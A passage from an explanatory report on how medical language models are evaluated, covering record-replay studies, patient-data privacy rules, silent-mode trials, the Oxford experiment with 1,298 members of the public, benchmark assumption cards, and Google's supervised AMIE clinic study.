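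This is much stronger evidence than an exam score, because the charts were real and had not been cleaned up. But the later records also contained the treating doctors' reasoning, so part of the credit for the 82% at admission belongs to the doctors who had already examined the patient and chosen the tests. The comparison with the two physicians was still fair, because they read the same notes. However, they were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency doctors, and could not see the patient.

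Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, since emergency decisions are often more about how urgent a case is and where the patient should go than about the exact diagnosis. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* (2026), Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected that the paper did not analyse where the model fails. The model's errors might cluster among elderly patients or people who speak little English, and an average over 76 people at one hospital would not show that.

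### Why hospitals rarely share their records

Hager and colleagues could not test GPT-4 because MIMIC's terms at the time barred users from sending the data to outside services such as OpenAI's. Brodeur and colleagues tested an OpenAI model through a private connection on Microsoft's cloud, but privacy rules prevent them from publishing the patients' data, so nobody else can rerun their test. Researchers often have to choose between using records that others can check and testing the strongest models.

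In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts how hospitals disclose identifiable health information. A hospital can de-identify a record by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates and most place names, as long as it knows of no way to identify the patient from what remains. It can also have an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. A hospital may also share a "limited data set", which keeps dates and towns. The recipient must sign a data use agreement that restricts how the records are used and forbids identifying or contacting the patients. MIMIC is de-identified, but its users still have to complete training and sign an agreement.

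The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to process health data only on certain grounds, such as explicit consent or scientific research with safeguards. Even when a code replaces the patient's name, the law still applies to anyone who can link the code back to the patient. The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since 2025, will let researchers apply for permits to analyse records inside secure computing environments, but most of its rules on research use apply only from 2029.

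Free text is harder to de-identify. A program can delete a column of birth dates, but a doctor's note may identify the patient in passing, for example as the mayor's daughter. *Evaluating GPT-4o for emergency disposition of complex respiratory cases with pulmonology consultation*, a replay at a Turkish hospital, used records from which researchers had removed identifying details on local computers. They then checked the records by hand before sending anything to the model. De-identification can also remove facts that a diagnosis depends on. Hager and colleagues' models had to diagnose the cause of abdominal pain without the patient's age or sex.

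Consent is usually a smaller obstacle for replays. The Turkish ethics committee waived it because the data were old and de-identified. *Extracting Pulmonary Embolism Diagnoses From Radiology Impressions Using GPT-4o*, a study at the US hospital system Virtua Health, received a waiver from the review board on the usual US grounds, including minimal risk. Patients in such studies may never learn that a model was tested on their charts.

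Some hospitals avoid sharing records by running the model where the records are held. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 on records in a secure environment at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals. They needed approval from the national research authority and from the hospitals' security and data protection offices. Clinicians chose 52 past stays. The team used 42 to develop the model's instructions and one had incomplete data, which left nine for the test. Junior doctors would accept eight of the nine letters with at most minor changes, and rated the clinical summary accurate in seven. With only nine letters, one bad letter changes the result by 11 percentage points.

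Other hospitals run a model on their own computers. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that several open models could find facts in patients' records accurately without data leaving the hospital, though they still made clinically significant errors. But a hospital can host only models whose developers release them. In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, a study of records from patients with a blood cancer, privacy requirements ruled out proprietary models, so the study could not test how they compared.

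A hospital that publishes a test set pays to clean the data, takes the blame for any leak and gains little in return, so researchers keep going back to MIMIC. The myeloma team used it as a second source of patients but found only 20 suitable ones, all from intensive care and with less detailed records, and did not count the result as external validation. The cases used by Hager and colleagues and by Brodeur and colleagues came from the same Boston hospital, so even agreement between the two studies would be weak evidence about patients elsewhere.

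### How silent mode works

A replay depends on records as they look afterwards, when late results have arrived and someone has corrected the mistakes. Silent mode tests the system on records as they are at the moment of decision. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, consider the method underused. A typical trial goes as follows:

1. The team fixes the version of the model, its instructions and the measure of success, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results.
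2. Engineers connect the model to the live record system. At Amsterdam UMC, as *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes, the program runs on a computing cluster between the hospital's data store and its EHR.
3. A set event starts each run. The Amsterdam program runs every morning on all heart patients with an appointment that day, and estimates each one's risk of an unplanned admission or death within two years.
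4. The system stores its output, with the time, where the treating staff will not use it.
5. The team waits for the outcome and compares it with the stored output.
6. If the model has done badly, the team looks for the cause, makes changes and runs the trial again on new patients.

Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, ran this kind of test on a program that predicts how long a heart patient will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the program made a hidden prediction at each of 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024, and the team checked the predictions against the actual stays.

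A live test can give very different results from a test on old records. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a program that reads ultrasound images to find blocked kidneys in children. Its accuracy fell from 0.90 on past data to 0.50 on live cases, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Accuracy recovered after the team fixed the problems. If the hospital had gone straight from past records to a pilot, doctors would have seen the program's results before those problems were fixed.

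These programs all produce a number or a category, which a computer can check against what later happened. But a language model may produce a page of advice, which someone has to read and judge whether it was right. This makes silent mode much less convenient and may help explain why published examples with language models tend to be partial.

*Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) tested a chatbot for clinicians who prepare patients for surgery at Singapore General Hospital. Five nurses and five junior doctors worked as usual and consulted a senior doctor when they needed to. They could put a question to the chatbot only after settling the decision, and they then recorded whether its answer agreed with the senior doctor's. The researchers called this silent deployment, although the clinicians saw the chatbot's answers. The hospital classed the study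 as quality assessment, so it needed no ethics approval.

Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, set out a plan that resembles silent mode in collecting data during live care. Their study in Rwanda records and transcribes conversations between community health workers and patients to find out whether a language model could help. The study is observational, so the model does not influence the health workers' decisions. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) is a replay study, but it avoids hand-picked cases by including every eligible patient admitted to an emergency intensive care unit in Shenzhen from April 2025 to March 2026. The models' output played no part in treatment. Neither study tests whether a model can run inside a live record system.

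### When the hidden output is right

Researchers who test a model on patient records without showing doctors its output may have to decide whether to speak up about what they see. For example, the model might list a heart attack as the most likely diagnosis for a woman whom doctors are about to send home with indigestion, and a researcher might notice in time to tell someone.

The argument for keeping a trial silent is that nobody yet knows whether the model's output is worth acting on. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 patients have a serious diagnosis that their doctors have missed. The model flags eight of them, but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50 people. Only 14% of its 58 warnings are right. Passing them all on would send about 50 people for tests they do not need, some of them risky. On this view, patients lose nothing when the warnings are withheld, because they get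 the same care they would have had without the trial.

That argument is weaker once someone has read a particular warning and found it convincing. Monette (2021), in *"Actionability" and the Ethics of Communicating Results to Study Participants*, contrasts the physician's established duty to put a patient's interests first with the less settled question of what a physician owes a research participant. Researchers who find an unexpected tumour on a brain scan usually tell the participant if the finding is reliable, serious and treatable. A missed heart attack is serious and treatable. It is harder to know whether the warning is reliable, since the silent trial is meant to measure that, but a cardiologist who looks at the same chart can often tell within minutes whether the warning is correct for that patient.

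The review *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) raises a related objection to trials that assign some patients to a silent arm. Withholding information that doctors could have acted on strains both equipoise and informed consent, and it becomes harder to defend as correct warnings accumulate. Sepsis can kill within hours, so these patients cannot wait for the final analysis.

The law gives only partial guidance. A treating doctor who never saw the model's output can hardly be at fault for ignoring it. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* discusses the UK's statutory duty of candour, which requires health organisations to be open with patients after harm, but the paper concerns systems that clinicians use. It is less clear whether a hospital would also have to disclose that a stored, unread output had contained the right diagnosis.

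Several safeguards can reduce the problem, each at some cost:

- The team can leave the output unopened until patients have gone home. This keeps the trial clean and spares researchers the dilemma, but it does so by making sure that nobody learns of a warning while it could still help.
- A clinician outside the research team can check the most serious warnings each day and call the treating doctor when the chart supports them. The team then has to analyse those patients separately, because their care was no longer unaffected.
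- The protocol can set a time limit and a level of accuracy at which the silent phase ends, so that the team does not withhold useful warnings for longer than it needs to.
- Clinicians can see the answer after they have committed to a decision, as in Singapore. Someone who can still act then sees every warning, though the clinician may change course, and the researchers lose a clean comparison.

An ethics committee can require the team to choose among these before the trial starts. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for safeguards on the system itself: checks on whether accuracy differs between patient groups, stress tests with unusual or damaged inputs, and a formal decision on whether the software counts as a medical device.

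Privacy protection can prevent researchers from following up on errors they find. If the hospital has removed every identifier, a researcher who spots a missed cancer cannot find the patient, and a data use agreement may forbid trying. A hospital can solve this by replacing names with codes and keeping the key that links them, but under European law the records then remain personal data for the hospital.

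### What clinicians do with the output

Silent mode can reveal slow responses and an unmanageable number of alerts. However, *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) points out that it cannot show whether the output would change what clinicians do. Researchers can estimate part of that effect from past records. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends off-policy evaluation, which in its simplest form gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the model would have advised. The estimate is reliable only if the records contain the doctors' reasons for treating those patients differently from others, and it assumes that doctors would follow the advice.

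That assumption is doubtful, because a silent trial of GPT-4 would not have predicted how doctors performed when they used it. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1 with results from earlier experiments in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. On questions about managing a patient, doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 41%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 alone and 34% for doctors without it. Xing suspects that the doctors with GPT-4 deferred to it. On a set of diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without it.

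In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured the response in real consultations in Kenya. They had physicians review 1,469 past consultations at 16 primary care clinics. Clinicians had pressed a button to ask for the system's advice and had read it before finishing their notes, so although the review was retrospective, the system had not run in silent mode. The system was an early version of the tool that a randomized trial later tested.

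The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of the consultations, but clinicians changed nothing in response to it in 62%. The reviewers found safety concerns in the clinicians' first notes in 547 consultations, and judged that the tool helped to remove a risk in 118. They also found harmful recommendations in 115 consultations, most often an unsuitable drug, and judged that clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of them. Follow-up found no patient who came to harm as a result. If the tool had run silently, the reviewers could still have counted the harmful recommendations, but they could not have seen which ones clinicians would add to patients' notes.

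## The Oxford experiment with 1,298 members of the public

People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms at home usually lack the training that the Kenyan clinicians could use to judge the software's advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help such people work out what is wrong and where to go for care. The patients were fictional, but real people typed the questions, and the models did much worse with these users than on their own.

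### Ten scenarios and two questions

Three doctors wrote ten short scenarios based on UK clinical guidance. The conditions ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung and bleeding around the brain. Each scenario described the patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history, and included some irrelevant details. The doctors revised each text until all three agreed on where the patient should go. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answer, then listed the conditions they would consider, and the team merged their lists into an answer key.

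The team recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. It randomly assigned them to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before answering) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group, and answered two questions about each:

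- Which healthcare service do you need? The five options were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance.
- Why did you choose it, and which medical conditions do you consider relevant? Participants answered in their own words.

The first answer had to match the doctors' choice. The second counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the key, even if it also included wrong ones.

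### The models alone and with users

The team also gave each scenario directly to the models, 60 times per model, and asked the same questions.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a model | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which means at most about 48% of them did. They were also more likely to name the dangerous conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags. The four groups did not differ detectably in their choice of service. Participants chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

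On the project's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement. The results support this for naming the condition, but not for deciding where to go, which probably matters more to a patient's safety. Accuracy also fell much less on where to go. The models alone averaged 56% on that question, so a user who always followed their advice would still have gone to the wrong place nearly half the time.

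The scoring may exaggerate the larger fall, from 95% to 34%. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one correct condition, so longer lists had a better chance, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average.

### Where information went missing

GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 66% of its conversations with participants, Llama 3 in 67% and Command R+ in 73%, all well below their rates when given the full scenario. Many participants then left the correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 39% were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

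To see why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important facts, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. One person given the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two people who had the brain-bleed scenario wrote similar messages to GPT-4o and received opposite advice. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but Bean and colleagues note that only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The model told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. StatsChat (2026), a New Zealand statistics blog, explains that even without the detail about sudden onset, a stiff neck is a sign of something very serious, and a doctor who heard about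 it would have asked how the headache began.

Other mistakes were clearly the models' own. Two replies focused on a term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended calling both a partial US phone number and Australia's emergency line, although all the participants were in the UK. Users sometimes caught such errors. One person with the kidney-stone scenario corrected Llama 3's misreading of the symptoms and reached the right answer.

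Participants' opinions of the models were a poor guide to how much the models had helped, so a hospital that relied on satisfaction ratings would have drawn the wrong conclusion. People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes, even though they were worse at naming the condition.

The team published the conversations, so other researchers can study them. *How sensitive do we want AI to be* (2026) took the longest ones from two scenarios and had two raters score them with a tool designed to assess how doctors communicate with patients. The raters had trouble applying the tool to software. When a model failed to reply, one rater interpreted this as a technical fault and the other as hostile behaviour.

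### Exam questions and simulated users did not predict the result

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. They picked 236 MedQA exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios and compared each model's score with how well people did when using it. The models nearly always scored higher on the exam questions than their users did on the scenarios, but the two sets of scores were largely unrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

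Simulated users were little better as a guide to how people would perform. The team told GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each of the three models, in 300 conversations overall. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right service 57% of the time, both higher rates than the human participants achieved.

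The simulated users also failed to predict which scenarios people would find hard. If they had predicted this perfectly, a scenario that was ten points easier for them would also have been ten points easier for people, giving a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a service and zero or slightly negative for naming a condition. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model. The simulated users also behaved far too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right service or all ten chose a wrong one.

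This is a reason to be cautious about tests such as DischargeBench. Its simulated patients may be more varied than those in the Oxford experiment, but physicians rather than members of the public judged how realistic they were.

### Splitting the fall from 95% to 34%

The difference between a model's benchmark score and its performance in use is called the evaluation-deployment gap. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, argue that it comes from assumptions that benchmark designers leave unstated. They write the gap as a sum:

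R_D − R_B = Σ Γₐ

R_B is the model's performance on the benchmark, R_D is its performance in use, and Γₐ is the change from dropping assumption a. The terms were estimated by making the Oxford benchmark more realistic one change at a time. In the original benchmark, doctors wrote the cases and the model answered in one step.

| What the test uses | Accuracy | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' full text, one message | 95% | |
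| Patients' own words, one message | 83% | 12 |
| Patients' own words, in conversation | 64% | 19 |
| The participant's final answer | 34% | 30 |

The 19-point fall is surprising, since a conversation lets people add what they first left out. The resulting 64% is slightly below the 66–73% of conversations in which Bean and colleagues found a relevant condition.

Raman and colleagues call the assumptions behind the first two falls **task assumptions**. They concern whether the benchmark's messages and replies resemble those in real use, and researchers can test them by collecting real conversations and comparing them with the benchmark. Designers can fix this part of the gap by improving the benchmark. They can replace the doctors' text with patients' messages if patients write shorter or vaguer ones, and include whole conversations if patients chat back and forth.

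**Outcome assumptions** concern what happens after the conversation. The Oxford benchmark counted the model's answer as the decision, but in practice the patient decides. Even a realistic benchmark conversation can show only that the model recommended an ambulance, not whether a patient would call one, so researchers have to observe what people do. Another outcome assumption is that a convenient measure, such as clinicians' opinion of the advice, reflects patients' health. Raman and colleagues find unmet assumptions of both kinds in Hager and colleagues' replays of hospital records, and an unmet outcome assumption in Abaluck and colleagues' study of health workers using a language model.

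### Why the order of steps matters

Raman and colleagues changed the wording of the queries first and the type of interaction second. In the opposite order, the figures of 12 and 19 might have been different. For example, conversation may do little harm when the first message contains every fact, but much more when it leaves some out. The two figures would still add up to 31, because the test would start at 95% and end at 64% either way. Raman and colleagues therefore offer the split as a rough ranking of which assumptions to test, not an exact measurement.

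The even split between task and outcome assumptions also depends on counting the effect of people's decisions last. Participants' final answers were correct about 53% as often as the models' replies in conversation (34 ÷ 64). If that ratio had held when the model worked from the doctors' full text, participants' decisions would have cut accuracy from 95% to about 50%. That 45-point fall would leave only 16 points for the wording and the conversation. With decisions counted first, a better benchmark could fix about a quarter of the gap instead of half.

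The final 30 points are also a remainder, covering everything the first two steps did not. Some participants may have rejected a correct suggestion, while others may have accepted the advice but written down only one of several conditions. The experiment also cannot test whether correct answers lead to better health, because no participants received treatment.

### Writing the assumptions down

Raman and colleagues propose that every benchmark come with a BenchmarkCard, a short form on which its designers state what the test assumes. A hospital or developer then checks each entry against its own plans. For the Oxford scenarios, the main entries are:

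| Question | Type | The benchmark | Use by the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the examples? | Task | Experienced doctors | Patients write their own |
| Do they contain all the necessary facts? | Task | Yes | Patients may leave some out |
| One message or a conversation? | Task | One message | A conversation |
| Does the model's answer count as the decision? | Outcome | Yes | No, the patient decides |
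| What does the score measure? | Outcome | Whether the model is right | The result depends on what the patient does |

The card is the starting point for a staged evaluation. A hospital that wanted to put a symptom chatbot on its website would go through five steps:

1. Choose the benchmark closest to the planned use and read its card for differences.
2. Collect a small sample of real queries and conversations from the patients who would use the chatbot.
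3. Measure how far accuracy falls on that sample, and improve the model until the fall is acceptably small.
4. Rank the outcome assumptions by how much they matter and whether earlier studies have already tested them.
5. Run a behavioural study or a randomized trial on the most important ones that remain.

If patients ignore good advice in step 5, the hospital can change the service instead of the model, for example by sending reminders. Raman and colleagues also want a public database of trials and tested assumptions, so that each hospital does not have to start from nothing.

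They answer the objection that all this costs too much by pointing out that the early steps need only a few samples and that the results show which expensive study is worth running. That seems right for steps 2 and 3, but step 5 may still require a trial with thousands of patients.

The hospital also has to set a minimum level of performance, because a small gap is not enough to make a system safe. A chatbot that chose the right service 43% of the time both on the benchmark and in use would have no gap. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the cards improve deployment decisions, and that their figures come from a single experiment.

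### Healthy participants and older models

Nobody in the Oxford experiment was seeking care for the illness they described, so a wrong answer could not delay anyone's treatment. The researchers could let the models reply without a doctor watching, which would be much harder to justify with sick people. They needed approval from a departmental ethics committee and informed consent from the participants. They collected all 2,400 responses in under eight weeks and paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total.

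Using written scenarios made the experiment less realistic, though it is unclear whether this made the results look better or worse. A person with gallstones knows where it hurts and can tell the model if it asks, while a participant has to find the answer in a text, which would make the experiment harder than real life. But participants also had their symptoms written out in clear English and were not in pain or afraid. Bean and colleagues recommend moving to more realistic tests once models succeed with scenarios like these. They also warn that results might differ for rare conditions, since all ten scenarios described common ones.

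The models' age is a more obvious limitation. The team finished collecting data in October 2024, but the paper did not appear until February 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), said the company had since phased out the tested model and that its current models were significantly better at health questions. The spokesperson cited internal data showing fewer hallucinations and fewer errors in potentially urgent situations.

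The 34% should therefore not be taken as an estimate of how well people do with today's chatbots. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, but they doubt that higher benchmark scores will necessarily lead to better results with real users, and their own comparison supports that doubt. The general models that now score up to 97% on exam questions may well help the public more than GPT-4o did, but their exam scores are not good evidence that they do.

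A test of a newer product suggests that choosing the right level of care is still difficult even without a human user. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 written cases to test OpenAI's health chatbot. According to Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room*, the chatbot was right in 93% of routine cases but only 48% of emergencies, and in the other 52% it recommended slower care than the patient needed. Some errors of this kind may come from how researchers ask the question. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise* (2026) examines the effect of multiple-choice formats, which the Oxford team also used for the choice of service.

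The closest thing to a replication is a larger Chinese trial, which finished in July 2025. Its registry entry, reproduced on the website Syfrah (2025), lists 6,360 participants and 48 scenarios but gives no results. One group uses the language model DeepSeek and the other a search engine. Participants first answer without help, then answer again after using their tool, so the researchers can see whether it changed their answers.

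The time limits for excluding participants in that trial could favour the language model. The researchers exclude anyone who finishes in under three minutes in the search group, or under six minutes in the DeepSeek group. If quick participants tend to be careless, the stricter limit would remove more of them from the DeepSeek group.

### What should follow from the result

In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), Adam Mahdi, a senior author, compares testing chatbots with testing medicines and calls for rigorous trials with diverse, real users. A response on BJGP Life, a website for general practitioners, recommends using language models as secretaries and assistants for now, and argues that they need far more work before they can be a patient's first point of contact.

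Many patients already use chatbots for health advice. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Flashman (2026) asks whether the NHS should help people use commercial chatbots more safely, although it has no obvious mandate to do so. Lessons could encourage people to tell the chatbot when a headache started or where a pain is. They would also have to cover how to use the chatbot's reply, because many participants in the experiment received a correct suggestion but left it out of their answer.

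## AMIE in a Boston clinic, with a doctor watching every conversation

Google has tested a medical chatbot on people seeking care for their own symptoms, whereas the participants in the Oxford experiment were healthy people working from a script. The chatbot, Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), uses a language model to interview patients by text and suggest possible diagnoses. Between April and November 2025, patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston chatted with AMIE before an urgent primary care appointment, while a physician watched every conversation live. The physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but the safety precautions affected who took part and what the study could measure.

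### From actors to patients

Google first tested AMIE in a format that medical schools use to examine students. Actors play patients with set symptoms, and examiners mark each interview against a checklist. In Google's version, the actors worked through 159 scenarios by text message with AMIE and with 20 primary care physicians. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* describes this study, by Tu and colleagues, as randomized and double-blind. AMIE did better than the physicians, but the physicians could only type, which is not how they normally see patients. One of the paper's reviewers noticed that the simulated conversations on which Google trained AMIE were far more concise than transcripts of real consultations.

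A later test with actors, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, followed each patient over several visits. AMIE's management plans were non-inferior to the physicians' plans, meaning they were not worse by more than a margin set in advance. Physicians did not do better than AMIE in any area of this test, though they did in two areas in the Boston clinic.

### How the study protected patients

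An institutional review board approved the Boston study, and the team registered it in advance, according to Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, which is Google's own account. Each patient went through these steps:

1. **Screening.** Staff looked for adults who had booked an appointment for a new complaint that was not an emergency. They left out pregnant patients, patients with a mental health complaint, people who did not speak English and people who had only a phone.
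2. **Consent.** A researcher explained the study by phone. Patients who agreed then signed an online form. The team assured them that refusing would not affect their care.
3. **The chat.** Up to five days before the appointment, the patient joined a video call, shared their screen and typed to AMIE. A physician trained as a supervisor watched with camera and microphone off.
4. **Stopping.** The supervisor had to end the chat if there was an immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, if the chat caused the patient serious distress, if the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop.
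5. **Debrief.** The supervisor spoke with the patient after the chat and could correct or add to what AMIE had written.
6. **Handover.** The patient's doctor received a transcript and a summary, including the possible diagnoses AMIE had listed for the patient. AMIE also wrote a management plan covering tests, treatment and follow-up, but the team stored it for research and showed it to neither the patient nor the doctor.

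The team began with a pilot in which five senior physicians saw ten patients. It then paused recruitment, as planned, while hospital staff read every transcript. The review led to no changes in the protocol. To protect patients' privacy, a hospital employee removed the identifiers by hand and a second person checked the result before Google received any transcripts.

Withholding the management plan gave patients strong protection, because a wrong treatment can do more direct harm than a wrong item on a list of possible diagnoses. But it also means the study cannot show what would have happened if patients or doctors had followed AMIE's advice.

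### How 1,452 visits became 98 patients

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Urgent care visits booked during the study | 1,452 |
| Patients who agreed by phone | 140 |
| Signed the form and began the chat | 114 |
| Completed the chat | 100 |
| Also attended the appointment | 98 |

The last two rows show why reports of the study give different totals. The team's March 2026 preprint leads with the 100 patients who completed the chat. *The Lancet* published the peer-reviewed version in October, and Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) counts the 98 who completed both the chat and the visit. The preprint had already used those 98 for most of its analysis. Of the other two patients, one was outside Massachusetts on the day, so the law did not allow the video appointment, and one had recovered. Both later saw their doctors, and missing the visit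 did not harm them.

Recruitment was slow, and the team doubled the payment it offered. Even so, only three or four patients a week completed a chat, in a clinic that booked more than 40 urgent visits a week.

Fourteen people began the chat but did not finish it. Seven had technical problems or departed from the protocol, and the system failed for five. The other two turned out to be ineligible, one because of a pregnancy and one because of a mental health problem. In both cases, the recorded reason for the visit differed from what the patient wanted to discuss. A hospital that used the same screening in routine care would let some ineligible patients through, perhaps with nobody watching the conversation.

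Patients could not use phones because they had to share their screens with the supervisor, which required a laptop or desktop in the study's set-up. AMIE itself needs only a text box. The computer requirement probably made the sample younger. About half of the participants were under 50, while more than half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60. Many participants were also comfortable with the technology, and 37% used a chatbot several times a week.

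The supervisors noticed that older patients needed longer conversations because they typed slowly, took many medicines and had complicated histories. AMIE most needed testing on patients like these, since a long list of medicines gives a chatbot more chances to miss something important, but the study had relatively few of them. The sample did resemble the clinic's other urgent care patients in sex ratio and in the share who were white.

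Live supervision also took up a lot of time for the seven physicians who shared the work. If setting up the call, watching the chat and debriefing the patient took 40 minutes per chat, the 100 completed chats would have needed about 67 hours, and covering all 1,452 visits would have taken nearly 970. This time was in addition to the appointments, since every patient was still due to see a clinician.

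### Corrections that did not count as stops

A supervisor could step in without ending the chat. The preprint reports three such cases. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. In another, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, AMIE had told a patient that the date of a past operation was in the future.

The published version has a higher count, possibly because it defines a correction more broadly. Live Well News reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement. That puts the rate between 3% and 6% of patients, which hardly supports the description of the additions as "frequent" in *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026).

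The content of the supervisors' additions matters more than their frequency. Two of the three cases in the preprint concerned emergencies, where a patient who gets incomplete advice at home may wait too long to seek care. The study correctly counted both as conversations without a safety stop, but a doctor had supplied the missing advice.

### What zero stops can rule out

Zero events in a small study do not mean that the true rate is zero. If each conversation has a probability p of needing a stop, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is usually taken to be the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

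(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three, which for 98 patients gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 98, or about 3%. If AMIE's true rate were 3%, supervisors could have expected about 44 stops in the clinic's 1,452 visits, yet one in twenty studies of 98 patients would have no stops. If the rate were 1%, 37% of such studies would have none. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 conversations without a stop.

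Even the 3% figure holds only if all the conversations tested the same system. AMIE had become slow because the research servers lacked computing power, so after 50 encounters the team replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting little loss of quality. Each version was therefore tested in only about 50 conversations, and zero stops in 50 is consistent with a true rate of up to 6%.

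The limit also applies only to the kinds of patients who took part. The study screened out people who needed emergency care, and none of the participants went on to an emergency department. It therefore did not test whether AMIE recognises a real patient who needs an ambulance, and the rule of three gives no limit for such patients because the sample included none.

Finally, the rule counts only the conversations that a supervisor stopped, so it would miss a dangerous omission that the supervisor failed to notice. A later review of the transcripts is somewhat reassuring. Physicians who had not supervised those conversations found few serious gaps, mainly an inadequate past medical history in two cases and family history in four. They also found one inadequate medication history.

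### How often AMIE was right

Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians from the study team read the patient's record, including later test results and specialists' notes, and settled on a final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's suggestions. Two of them then checked whether AMIE's list contained that diagnosis or something very close to it. A match was first on the list in 55 of the 98 cases (56%), among the first three in 73, and among the first seven in 88 (90%).

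The 90% in the study's summary is therefore the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere in AMIE's list of seven. Such a list can help a doctor avoid overlooking something, but it is much less useful to a patient who wants to know what is wrong.

The final diagnoses were also not independent of AMIE, because the treating doctors had often read its list before seeing the patient. In 52 cases, the diagnosis rested on a doctor's judgement, without a test to confirm it. If a doctor adopted a wrong suggestion from AMIE and the patient recovered anyway, the study would have counted the suggestion as correct. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in these 52 cases, but they may just have been easier, since many urgent complaints are minor and go away without treatment. The 46 cases confirmed by a laboratory test, scan or similar investigation are better evidence, and AMIE's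 accuracy remained high in those.

### The comparison with the patients' doctors

A panel of eight physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and management plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients. Three members rated each case, and the team used the middle rating. There was no statistically significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but the clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective.

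Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam say these two gaps are to be expected, because AMIE could not read the patient's record or carry out a physical examination, and the clinicians also knew how their clinic worked. This explanation is reasonable, since a doctor who has felt the patient's abdomen may be able to skip a scan that AMIE would have to recommend. But a hospital that used AMIE the same way would have the same problem and would have to pay for the scan.

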